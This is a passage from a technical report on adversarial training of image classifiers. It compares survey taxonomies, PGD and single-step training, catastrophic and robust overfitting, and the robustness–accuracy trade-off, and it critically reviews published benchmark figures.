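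The boundaries between the groups are hard to justify. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a network's scores for an image and for its adversarial version. TRADES, the best-known regularisation method, penalises differences between the network's outputs for the same two images. Qian and colleagues put adversarial logit pairing in the conventional group and TRADES in the manifold group, although the two penalties do nearly the same thing.

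Zhao and colleagues organise their survey around a general training program, which makes theirs the most practical of the four schemes. In outline, the program does the following:

1. It enlarges or alters the dataset.
2. It chooses a starting perturbation for each image.
3. It chooses the labels that the attack will use, and runs the attack against a network.
4. It chooses the labels for training, which may differ from those used in the attack.
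5. It computes the training loss on the perturbed image and updates the weights.

The network attacked in step 3 can differ from the one whose weights change in step 5, so the program also covers methods that train on adversarial examples made by attacking other networks. Most published methods alter only one or two steps, which is why researchers can often combine them.

Zhao and colleagues group the possible changes into data enhancement, network design and training configurations. They put PGD training under data enhancement, along with extra photographs and image cropping, because they treat adversarial examples as another way to diversify the training data. Training configurations is a broad category that includes losses, labels, weight perturbations, optimisers and learning rates.

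A Chinese review, *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (2023), uses a simpler scheme that separates generating adversarial examples from training the model to resist them. These two steps roughly match the inner and outer parts of the min-max problem.

The next table shows where the four main reviews put the methods that this report assigns to each family.

| Family in this report | Bai and colleagues | Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud | Qian and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
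|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | PGD benchmark; curriculum; adaptive budget; efficient | PGD and basic iterative method; single-step relatives under FGSM | Conventional | Data enhancement (adversarial) |
| Regularisation-based | Regularisation | Subheading under PGD | Split between conventional and manifold | Training configurations (losses) |
| Ensemble | Ensemble | Ensemble models | Conventional | Network design (several models) |
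| Data-centric | Semi-supervised; some augmentation under "others" | Subheading under PGD; some augmentation under extensions | Robust generalisation | Data enhancement (extra data and augmentation) |
| Representation-level | Split between regularisation and "others" | Mostly under new perturbation methods | Mostly manifold | Split between data enhancement and training configurations |

The reviews classify ensemble methods most consistently. Two give them their own heading, and a third has a clear place for them. The reviews are least consistent about representation-level methods. None of the four has a heading for these alone, so a reader who wants to know how well they work has to look in several places.

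### Methods that fit several families

Adversarial weight perturbation alters the network's weights as well as its inputs. During training, the program looks for a small change v to the weights that raises the loss on images that are already perturbed:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ].

It then updates θ so that the loss stays low even at the perturbed weights. The aim is to find weights around which the loss is flat, because flatness tends to go with better robustness on new images. Zhao and colleagues list the method under training configurations, and Qian and colleagues under robust generalisation. The choice matters little, but regularisation seems the best place for it because it works as a regulariser in seeking flatness, although its second search would also suit the projected gradient family.

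Robust distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a robust "teacher", fits several categories. In one version, the student learns to give the correct label on clean images and, on perturbed images, to match the teacher's output for the clean original. This resembles an ensemble because it uses two networks, although only the student classifies images after training. It also changes the data, because the teacher's probabilities replace some of the original labels. The matching term is also a regulariser, and would become a penalty like that of TRADES if it used the student's own output on the clean image instead of the teacher's. Zhao and colleagues discuss distillation mainly as a choice of loss, but also mention it among methods that use several models.

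Such overlaps matter most when someone tries to explain a gain in robustness. A loss that penalises the gap between a network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy needs no correct label, so it can use unlabelled images. Bai and colleagues note that the three leading papers on unlabelled data all depend on this idea and split the training objective much as TRADES does, using labelled images to train classification and unlabelled ones to train stability. If a network trained this way outperforms one trained with plain PGD on labelled images alone, the new data and the new loss may both have contributed. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to train four networks, with and without the extra data under each loss.

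### Where the reviewers agree

All four reviews describe FGSM and PGD as central to the field. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud conclude that most research concerns these two attacks, and that researchers usually modify them or add terms to the loss. Bai and colleagues call PGD training the standard method in practice. Qian and colleagues add that nearly every paper on adversarial training evaluates it.

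The reviewers also agree that there are trade-offs among clean accuracy, robustness and training time. In a table by Zhao and colleagues, a ResNet, a common type of image network, reached 94.40% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 24 minutes of ordinary training but had no robustness under AutoAttack. PGD training gave 82.57% clean accuracy and 48.77% robust accuracy, and took 199 minutes. That is about eight times as long, within the range of 3 to 30 times that Bai and colleagues cite.

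Researchers agree less on whether robustness has to reduce accuracy on clean images. Some have built simple classification problems in which it must. Bai and colleagues give more weight to a 2020 study of real image datasets, which found that images of different classes usually lie more than 2ε apart. At that distance, the regions of radius ε around two images can't overlap, so a classifier could in principle label every point in both regions correctly. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist.

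This is a good argument that the conflict is not built into the datasets at the usual budgets. It doesn't show that training can find such a classifier from a limited number of images, or that the classifier would work on new ones. Bai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the loss of accuracy may result from current training methods.

Poor generalisation is another shared concern. Qian and colleagues give the example of a network that reached about 92% robust accuracy on its training images but only 53% on test images. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud name generalisation and overfitting as the most common problems in the papers they reviewed. Zhao and colleagues add that adversarial training makes some classes much more robust than others, so a good average can conceal a class that remains easy to attack. This problem gets little attention in the earlier reviews.

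The reviewers in 2021 and 2022 also found little research on attacks that differ from those used in training, for example in norm or budget. Researchers have since worked on this, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues described training against mixtures of norms, changes in colour and brightness, and changes in viewpoint.

The weakness remained. In their table of ImageNet results, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps 35.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 18.2% under an ℓ2 attack and 3.9% under an ℓ1 attack. The largest network in the table, with about 40 times as many weights and far more training data, keeps 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7% under the same attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of nine sources on robustness evaluation, cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

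### Why the results tables do not give a ranking

Bai and colleagues collect 33 published results in one table, grouped under their headings. They list no clean accuracies or AutoAttack results. The table below shows the highest figure under each of the six main headings, along with their PGD benchmark.

| Heading | Highest accuracy listed | Attack | ε | Network | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
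| Efficient | 90.03% | PGD, 100 steps | 0.3 | Wide ResNet | MNIST |
| Regularisation | 84.03% | Carlini–Wagner, 10 steps | 0.031 | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Adaptive budget | 73.38% | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Curriculum | 69.27% | PGD, 7 steps | 8/255 | DenseNet-161 | CIFAR-10 |
| Semi-supervised | 63.10% | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Ensemble | 52.40% | PGD, 20 steps | 0.01 | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 |
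| PGD benchmark | 45.80% | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 |

The table's 33 rows cover twelve attack settings, eight budgets and five datasets, so their results are not directly comparable. Ranking the methods by their best results would put those designed to save time first, but only because the best result for those methods is on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are much easier to defend than photographs.

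A fairer comparison would keep only the rows that share a dataset, a budget and an attack. The largest such group has seven results, ranging from 42.40% to 73.38%, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with 20 steps. It contains no ensemble or semi-supervised methods, so it can't be used to rank the families. Only four of the seven results come from a Wide ResNet, a wider variant of the ResNet, and Wide ResNets themselves vary greatly in size.

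All three ensemble results use unusual budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.09 (about 1.3/255, 2.6/255 and 23/255). The third ensemble keeps 46.30% accuracy at nearly three times the standard budget. Zhao and colleagues report that a PGD-trained network kept only 29.34% under PGD, and 21.98% under AutoAttack, at 16/255. An ensemble that did so much better at a larger budget would be extraordinary if the attacker had full access to it. The figure more likely comes from an attacker who worked through a substitute model, but Bai and colleagues have no column for the attacker's knowledge.

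Scores measured under the same attack aren't always fairly comparable either. Two methods in the table were tested on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. Feature scattering kept 47.20% accuracy and the other method kept 29.40%. However, Qian and colleagues report that feature scattering's performance "degrades substantially" under stronger attacks, so its lead may mostly reflect how poorly PGD works against it.

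### Doubtful entries

Several of the figures that Bai and colleagues list can't mean what they appear to mean:

- **TRADES.** They list 84.03% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack. Zhao and colleagues report 46.22% for TRADES under an attack of the same name, and a *clean* accuracy of only 82.03%. The two networks differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 38 points. The attack behind the higher figure was probably very weak.
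- **Friendly adversarial training.** This curriculum method stops each attack early. Its listed accuracy is 49.86% at 16/255, about 20 points above the figure that Zhao and colleagues report for PGD training at that budget. Probably 16/255 was the budget for training, and the researchers tested the network at a smaller one.
- **Self-supervised training.** The listed accuracy is 50.40% on ImageNet at ε = 0.3, which is 19 times the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The figure probably belongs to CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
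- **Adaptive budgets on ImageNet.** One method has 59.28% at 8/255 under 1,000 steps of PGD. A regularisation method on the same architecture has 47.00% at half the budget and with a twentieth of the steps. The higher figure may come from a targeted attack, which is much harder to carry out when there are 1,000 classes, but the table doesn't separate targeted from untargeted attacks.

At least some of these entries are probably copying errors. Even with every entry corrected, the methods would still have faced different tests.

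Reviewers have also repeated claims that other researchers had already refuted. Bai and colleagues list 27.90% for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, but note in the text that later work found the original version ineffective. A year later, Qian and colleagues wrote that combining logit pairing with PGD training substantially improves robustness to white-box and black-box attacks, and did not mention the refutation in their account of the method.

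In their 2025 review, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that defensive distillation, an older defence that trains a network on softened labels, cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. They attribute this to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. That is a textbook case of gradient masking, and Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence in 2016, but the review mentions neither point. A favourable description in a review, even a recent one, is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

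### Comparisons under a common protocol

The CIFAR-10 tables by Zhao and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They list one training length and one learning-rate schedule for all the methods, and most rows include AutoAttack results. TRADES leads PGD training by 0.70 percentage points at each network's best point in training and by 1.33 at the end. It is slightly behind under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Bai and colleagues had credited TRADES with a 10% reduction in error over PGD training, so a stronger attack and a shared training schedule appear to remove most of its advantage.

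Even differences of this size are hard to trust, because PGD training scores differently in two tables. One lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 48.77%, or 48.23% at the end of training. The other lists 46.37% at practically the same budget. This gap of around two points is larger than TRADES's lead over PGD.

The gap between two fast, single-step methods depends heavily on which table is used. In one, FGSM-MEP, which reuses information from earlier attacks, scores 48.23%, well ahead of the 39.29% for GradAlign, which keeps gradients consistent around each image. In the other, the two methods are nearly equal, at 45.28% and 44.66%.

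Zhao and colleagues probably combined their own runs with published results, and they do not mark which rows are which. A third fast method, N-FGSM, has the same figures in both tables to two decimal places, although the tables name different versions of the ResNet and the other repeated methods have different figures in each. At least one entry also looks wrong. For ZeroGrad at 16/255, they report 6.37% accuracy under PGD and 19.07% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

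None of the four main reviews pools its results in a meta-analysis, which would combine several estimates of the same quantity and give more weight to the more precise ones. Robust accuracies measured under different attacks and budgets are not estimates of the same quantity. They are also hard to weight when researchers report a single trained network and don't report how much the result varies between runs.

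A more promising approach would be to pool each method's gain over the PGD baseline in its own paper, where the network, dataset and attack are normally the same for both. The pooled result could still mislead, because some baselines are badly tuned, which makes the methods compared with them look better. Bai and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that many improvements were smaller than claimed, and that basic settings such as the learning-rate schedule and early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress. Gradient masking would also inflate the gains of some methods more than others.

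The remaining way to compare the methods is for one team to retrain them all and attack them in the same way. In the Japanese survey *Adversarial Training*, Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2022) report doing this for a selection of typical methods. They used common datasets and networks, compared classification accuracy, and measured how each method arranges images in the network's internal feature space. Their abstract gives no figures, and the Information Processing Society of Japan restricts the full report to members of its computer-vision group.

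## Training on projected gradient attacks

PGD training, which Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the starting point for most later methods.

### The algorithm

For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It gives every image a random starting perturbation δ, choosing each entry uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. It computes the gradient g of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed.
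3. It moves every entry of δ by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects the result back onto the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting just means clipping: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε). It also keeps the pixel values of x + δ in their valid range.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K gradient steps.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and updates the weights once.

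For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, a step size of α = 2/255 and K = 7 steps. If one colour value starts with a perturbation of +3/255 and its gradient stays positive, the perturbation grows to +5/255 and +7/255, then clipping stops it at +8/255. A perturbation that starts at −8/255 can reach only +6/255 in seven steps, so the starting point can affect the result. The researchers ran the attack only once per image in each batch because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

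### Why the update uses the perturbed image

Step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and moves when they change. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed perturbations. If the loss is continuously differentiable and only one perturbation, δ*, reaches the maximum, then

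∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

A toy loss with one weight θ and one input value, perturbed by δ, shows why the movement of δ* doesn't affect the gradient. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 3, the worst δ is 3 and the loss is 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1, the loss at the old δ rises by 0.3, to 4.8. The worst δ is now 3.1, where the loss is 4.805, so moving δ adds only 0.005. As the change in θ gets smaller, this extra amount shrinks much faster than the increase at the old δ, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

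For deep networks the justification is only approximate. Common components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have points where the derivative jumps. PGD may also fail to find the worst perturbation. The update then lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the loss at the worst one could stay the same or even rise.

Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist other attacks that rely on the gradient of the loss. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

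### The original results

On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained this way labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the trained network's accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

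These figures have held up well compared with others in the field. AutoAttack later measured robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on MNIST. They are now mainly of historical interest, because better training settings have since raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 above 50% with a smaller network.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires larger networks than clean accuracy does. Small MNIST networks that could learn from clean images ended up predicting the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

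### Cost and cheaper versions

Each gradient step of the attack takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update takes one more of each. PGD training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, while ordinary training takes one. This is about 11 times as much computation when K = 10 and about eight times as much when K = 7.

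FGSM training is the direct alternative that needs the least compute. It takes one step of size ε from the clean image, so each update needs two passes. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε it gave no robustness to PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided the extra passes. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the input. Free training uses these to update the weights and the perturbation together, and does so m times on each batch. To keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training, it goes through the dataset only 1/m as many times. The perturbation is always slightly out of date, because its gradient comes from the weights before their latest update.

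The number of repeats, m, trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, m = 2 gave 91.45% clean accuracy but only 33% to 35% robust accuracy under four attacks. With m = 8, clean accuracy fell to 85.96% and robust accuracy rose to between 46% and 47%. Raising m to 10 lowered both. Training took about 13 hours in each case.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, then showed that FGSM training could work after all if each perturbation began at a random point. Their method, usually called RS-FGSM, draws noise η uniformly between −ε and ε and computes

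δ = clip(η + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε),

with α = 1.25ε. It costs the same two passes as FGSM training, and in their tests it was about as robust as free training and PGD training. They also found that it could fail suddenly and completely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, when accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training set.

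Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack had stopped finding damaging perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. This is gradient masking, and a weak test can miss it completely. Against a three-step PGD attack, robust accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse.

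Random starts delay the problem but don't remove it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that at ε = 16/255 RS-FGSM kept 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. The problem also occurs on larger images. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, cite published ImageNet results in which FGSM training at 6/255 left 0.08% robust accuracy.

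### Proposed causes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a poor linear approximation of the loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear across the budget, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. They argue that random starts help by shortening the perturbation, and that the variety of examples matters little. With α = 1.25ε, clipping makes the typical RS-FGSM perturbation about 11% shorter than the FGSM one, close to the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradients at neighbouring points.

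Length can't be the whole explanation. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge Aranda, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds noise that can exceed the ε limit and doesn't clip the result. With noise of up to 2ε, a common setting, the noise alone is typically 15% longer than an FGSM perturbation, yet N-FGSM is much more stable than RS-FGSM.

Mehouachi and Jabari instead measure how concentrated the gradient is, using the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is roughly the number of input values that contribute to the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is 3,072 if all 3,072 gradient entries are equally large, and about 100 if 100 are equally large and the rest are close to zero. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in both cases, so when the gradient is concentrated, most of the perturbation follows entries that carry little information. The ratio drops sharply when catastrophic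 overfitting begins.

Their remedy, ℓp-FGSM, replaces the equal steps with

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At p = 2 the perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and as p grows it approaches the FGSM perturbation. In experiments with a fixed p, low values gave weak robustness and high values led to collapse. The full method therefore sets p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated.

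Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a network that, after the collapse, had almost completely lost the features it previously shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger.

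Pan's explanation concerns the weights. Many training programs keep a moving average of recent weights alongside the current ones. In Pan's experiment, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to move the network back to the robust weights. This helps explain why the network doesn't recover, but it explains less about why the network leaves those weights in the first place.

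These accounts may well describe different aspects of the same event. Gradients, features and weights all change at about the time of the collapse, so timing alone can't show which is the cause. The case for misaligned gradients currently seems strongest, because the misalignment begins before the collapse. Pan found that the training attack's alignment with PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Preventing misalignment also helps preserve robustness. In Mehouachi and Jabari's tests at 16/255, GradAlign kept 26.24% accuracy under PGD, while RS-FGSM had none.

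### Single-step methods under AutoAttack

The next table gives AutoAttack results from Mehouachi and Jabari for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They averaged each figure over three runs.

| ε | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At 8/255, ℓp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 0.8 points, which is too small to mean much when each result varies by about half a point between runs. The RS-FGSM result is also unstable. A separate table in the same paper lists it at 0% at 8/255 under PGD, normally the weaker attack, so the two figures must come from different training runs.

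The order reversed when Mehouachi and Jabari tested their method under a protocol designed by other researchers, with ℓp-FGSM scoring 46.8% and N-FGSM 47.8%. Adding a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs raised ℓp-FGSM to 49.6%. On CIFAR-100, ℓp-FGSM without these additions suffered catastrophic overfitting late in training, so choosing p adaptively doesn't reliably prevent it.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained 21 methods with the same ResNet-18, training schedule and data. They ran each method three times and kept the weights that did best under PGD on a held-out validation set. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

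| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| RS-FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 44 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 min |
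| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

FGSM scores 37.3% here and 0% in the previous table, probably because Pan and Yao's selection rule picks weights from before the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training. LIET removes information about the label from the attack, and NuAT adds a penalty to the loss. *SORA* (2026) reviews another group of fixes, which adjust the step size during training.

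Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training at much lower cost. "Surpass" is too generous for CIFAR-10. The single-step methods used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row of the table, and none of them beats it. But LIET and NuAT come within about half a point in roughly 40% of the time, which is still a large saving. (Pan and Yao also helped to design LIET.)

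Stability on harder datasets is a bigger concern. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, NuAT had only 10.2% robust accuracy, compared with 19.8% for PGD training with averaged weights and 19.9% for LIET.

Pan's later method is another attempt to make single-step training dependable. If accuracy under PGD on the validation images falls more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their moving average. Pan's underlying training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. AutoAttack accuracy with the rule averaged 50.45%, practically level with PGD training. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved because, as Pan notes, they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights lose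 their robustness too.

### Changing the strength of the attack

PGD training uses the same budget and number of steps for every image throughout training. Curriculum training strengthens the attack gradually, which makes sense given that the small MNIST networks learned nothing from strong attacks. The evidence that it produces more robust networks is weak, though, because the best result that Bai and colleagues list for it was measured against a seven-step PGD attack. The evidence for adaptive-budget methods is also weak. Their best listed result, 73.38% under 20-step PGD, is 17 points above the best result under that attack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. A larger network could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, and without an AutoAttack result, gradient masking is a real possibility.

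Friendly adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss that still causes a mistake, instead of the one with the highest loss, on the theory that the worst perturbations make training too conservative. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) uses AutoAttack to compare it with plain PGD training and two methods that vary the perturbation budget by pixel. PART gives unimportant pixels a smaller budget, while SIP-AT, the paper's own method, leaves important pixels unperturbed. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

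| Dataset and network | PGD | Friendly | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4 / 28.4 | 79.5 / 23.0 | 80.0 / 34.9 | 82.3 / 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 83.9 / 45.5 | 83.5 / 24.2 | 78.5 / 33.8 | 86.1 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0 / 14.8 | 58.3 / 11.7 | 52.9 / 14.5 | 59.0 / 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 57.4 / 17.2 | 63.0 / 15.5 | 51.8 / 14.8 | 63.9 / 13.0 |

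At the full budget, friendly training is less robust than PGD training in all four rows. PART and SIP-AT are less robust in three and beat PGD training only on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the PGD baseline looks badly trained. That baseline kept 28.4%, while Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network of the same type kept 44.3%.

The methods do better against smaller perturbations. On the same ResNet-18 at 2/255, friendly training kept 65.3% and PGD training 62.1%. On a dataset of bird photographs, friendly training beat PGD training at every budget tested, although both kept less than 8% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter more in practice, citing a survey in which 330 people spotted perturbations of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. This is reasonable where a person checks the images. But a developer who cares mainly about small perturbations could also run PGD training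 with a smaller ε, a comparison they didn't include.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

PGD training avoids the sudden collapse of single-step methods but has a slower problem of its own. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely harms accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it does. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. From then on, robust accuracy kept improving on the training images and fell on the test images. They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried, using PGD attacks with ℓ∞ budgets:

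| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues used it to re-examine the gains that newer methods had reported over PGD training. The leading example was TRADES, which changes the loss and had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, so the published result had also depended on early stopping. They concluded that early stopping alone could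 match the gains of almost all the recent methods.

For this comparison they chose the stopping point by test accuracy, which gives a slightly optimistic figure. The effect seems small, since in a separate experiment, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images gave a result only 0.2 points worse than the best possible choice. They also tested with PGD attacks because AutoAttack was not yet available. Zhao and colleagues' later AutoAttack comparison, in which TRADES barely led PGD training, broadly supports their result.

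Rice and colleagues then tested the standard remedies for overfitting. Penalties on large weights, two forms of data augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules all did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but overfitted just as clearly. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a significant improvement.

The cause is still unsettled. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites studies that point to memorised training examples and to sharp loss landscapes, where small changes in the weights raise the loss greatly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* extends its account of forgotten shared features to this gradual decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the decline to the min-max problem, in which the attack and the training use the same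 loss. In its alternative, the attack maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while training still minimises an ordinary loss. Robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments with this method.

Weight averaging is a simpler partial remedy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% with almost no extra training time, even though they had already selected the best weights for both versions. That gain is larger than most of the differences between competing methods in this section, so a new method's advantage means little unless the baseline uses both early stopping and weight averaging.

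## Adding regularisation terms to the loss

PGD training updates the weights using only the loss on perturbed images. Regularisation-based methods keep the search for damaging perturbations but change that loss, usually by adding a penalty. Under AutoAttack, most of these additions have gained little over well-tuned PGD training, and one well-known penalty made networks look robust when they were not.

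### Why robustness may cost clean accuracy

The best-known of these losses came from an attempt to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

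A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all the weak features predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which cuts the accuracy of this classifier to 0.1%. The same attack cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

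Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, the limit is 19%. A classifier with a total error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of the 5% of clean inputs on which x₁ is wrong. Shifting the weak features of an input on which x₁ is right makes it look exactly like a clean input from the other class with a wrong x₁, so the classifier assigns it to the other class at least four fifths of the time. It therefore classifies correctly at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. (If it made its errors elsewhere, the figure would be even lower.) At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%.

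Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures of a classifier under attack into two kinds. It may already misclassify the clean image (natural error), or it may classify the clean image correctly but have a decision boundary within ε of it (boundary error). Every failure is one or the other, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

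*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives an example in which points lie on a line and the correct label switches every ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

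### Whether the trade-off is inherent

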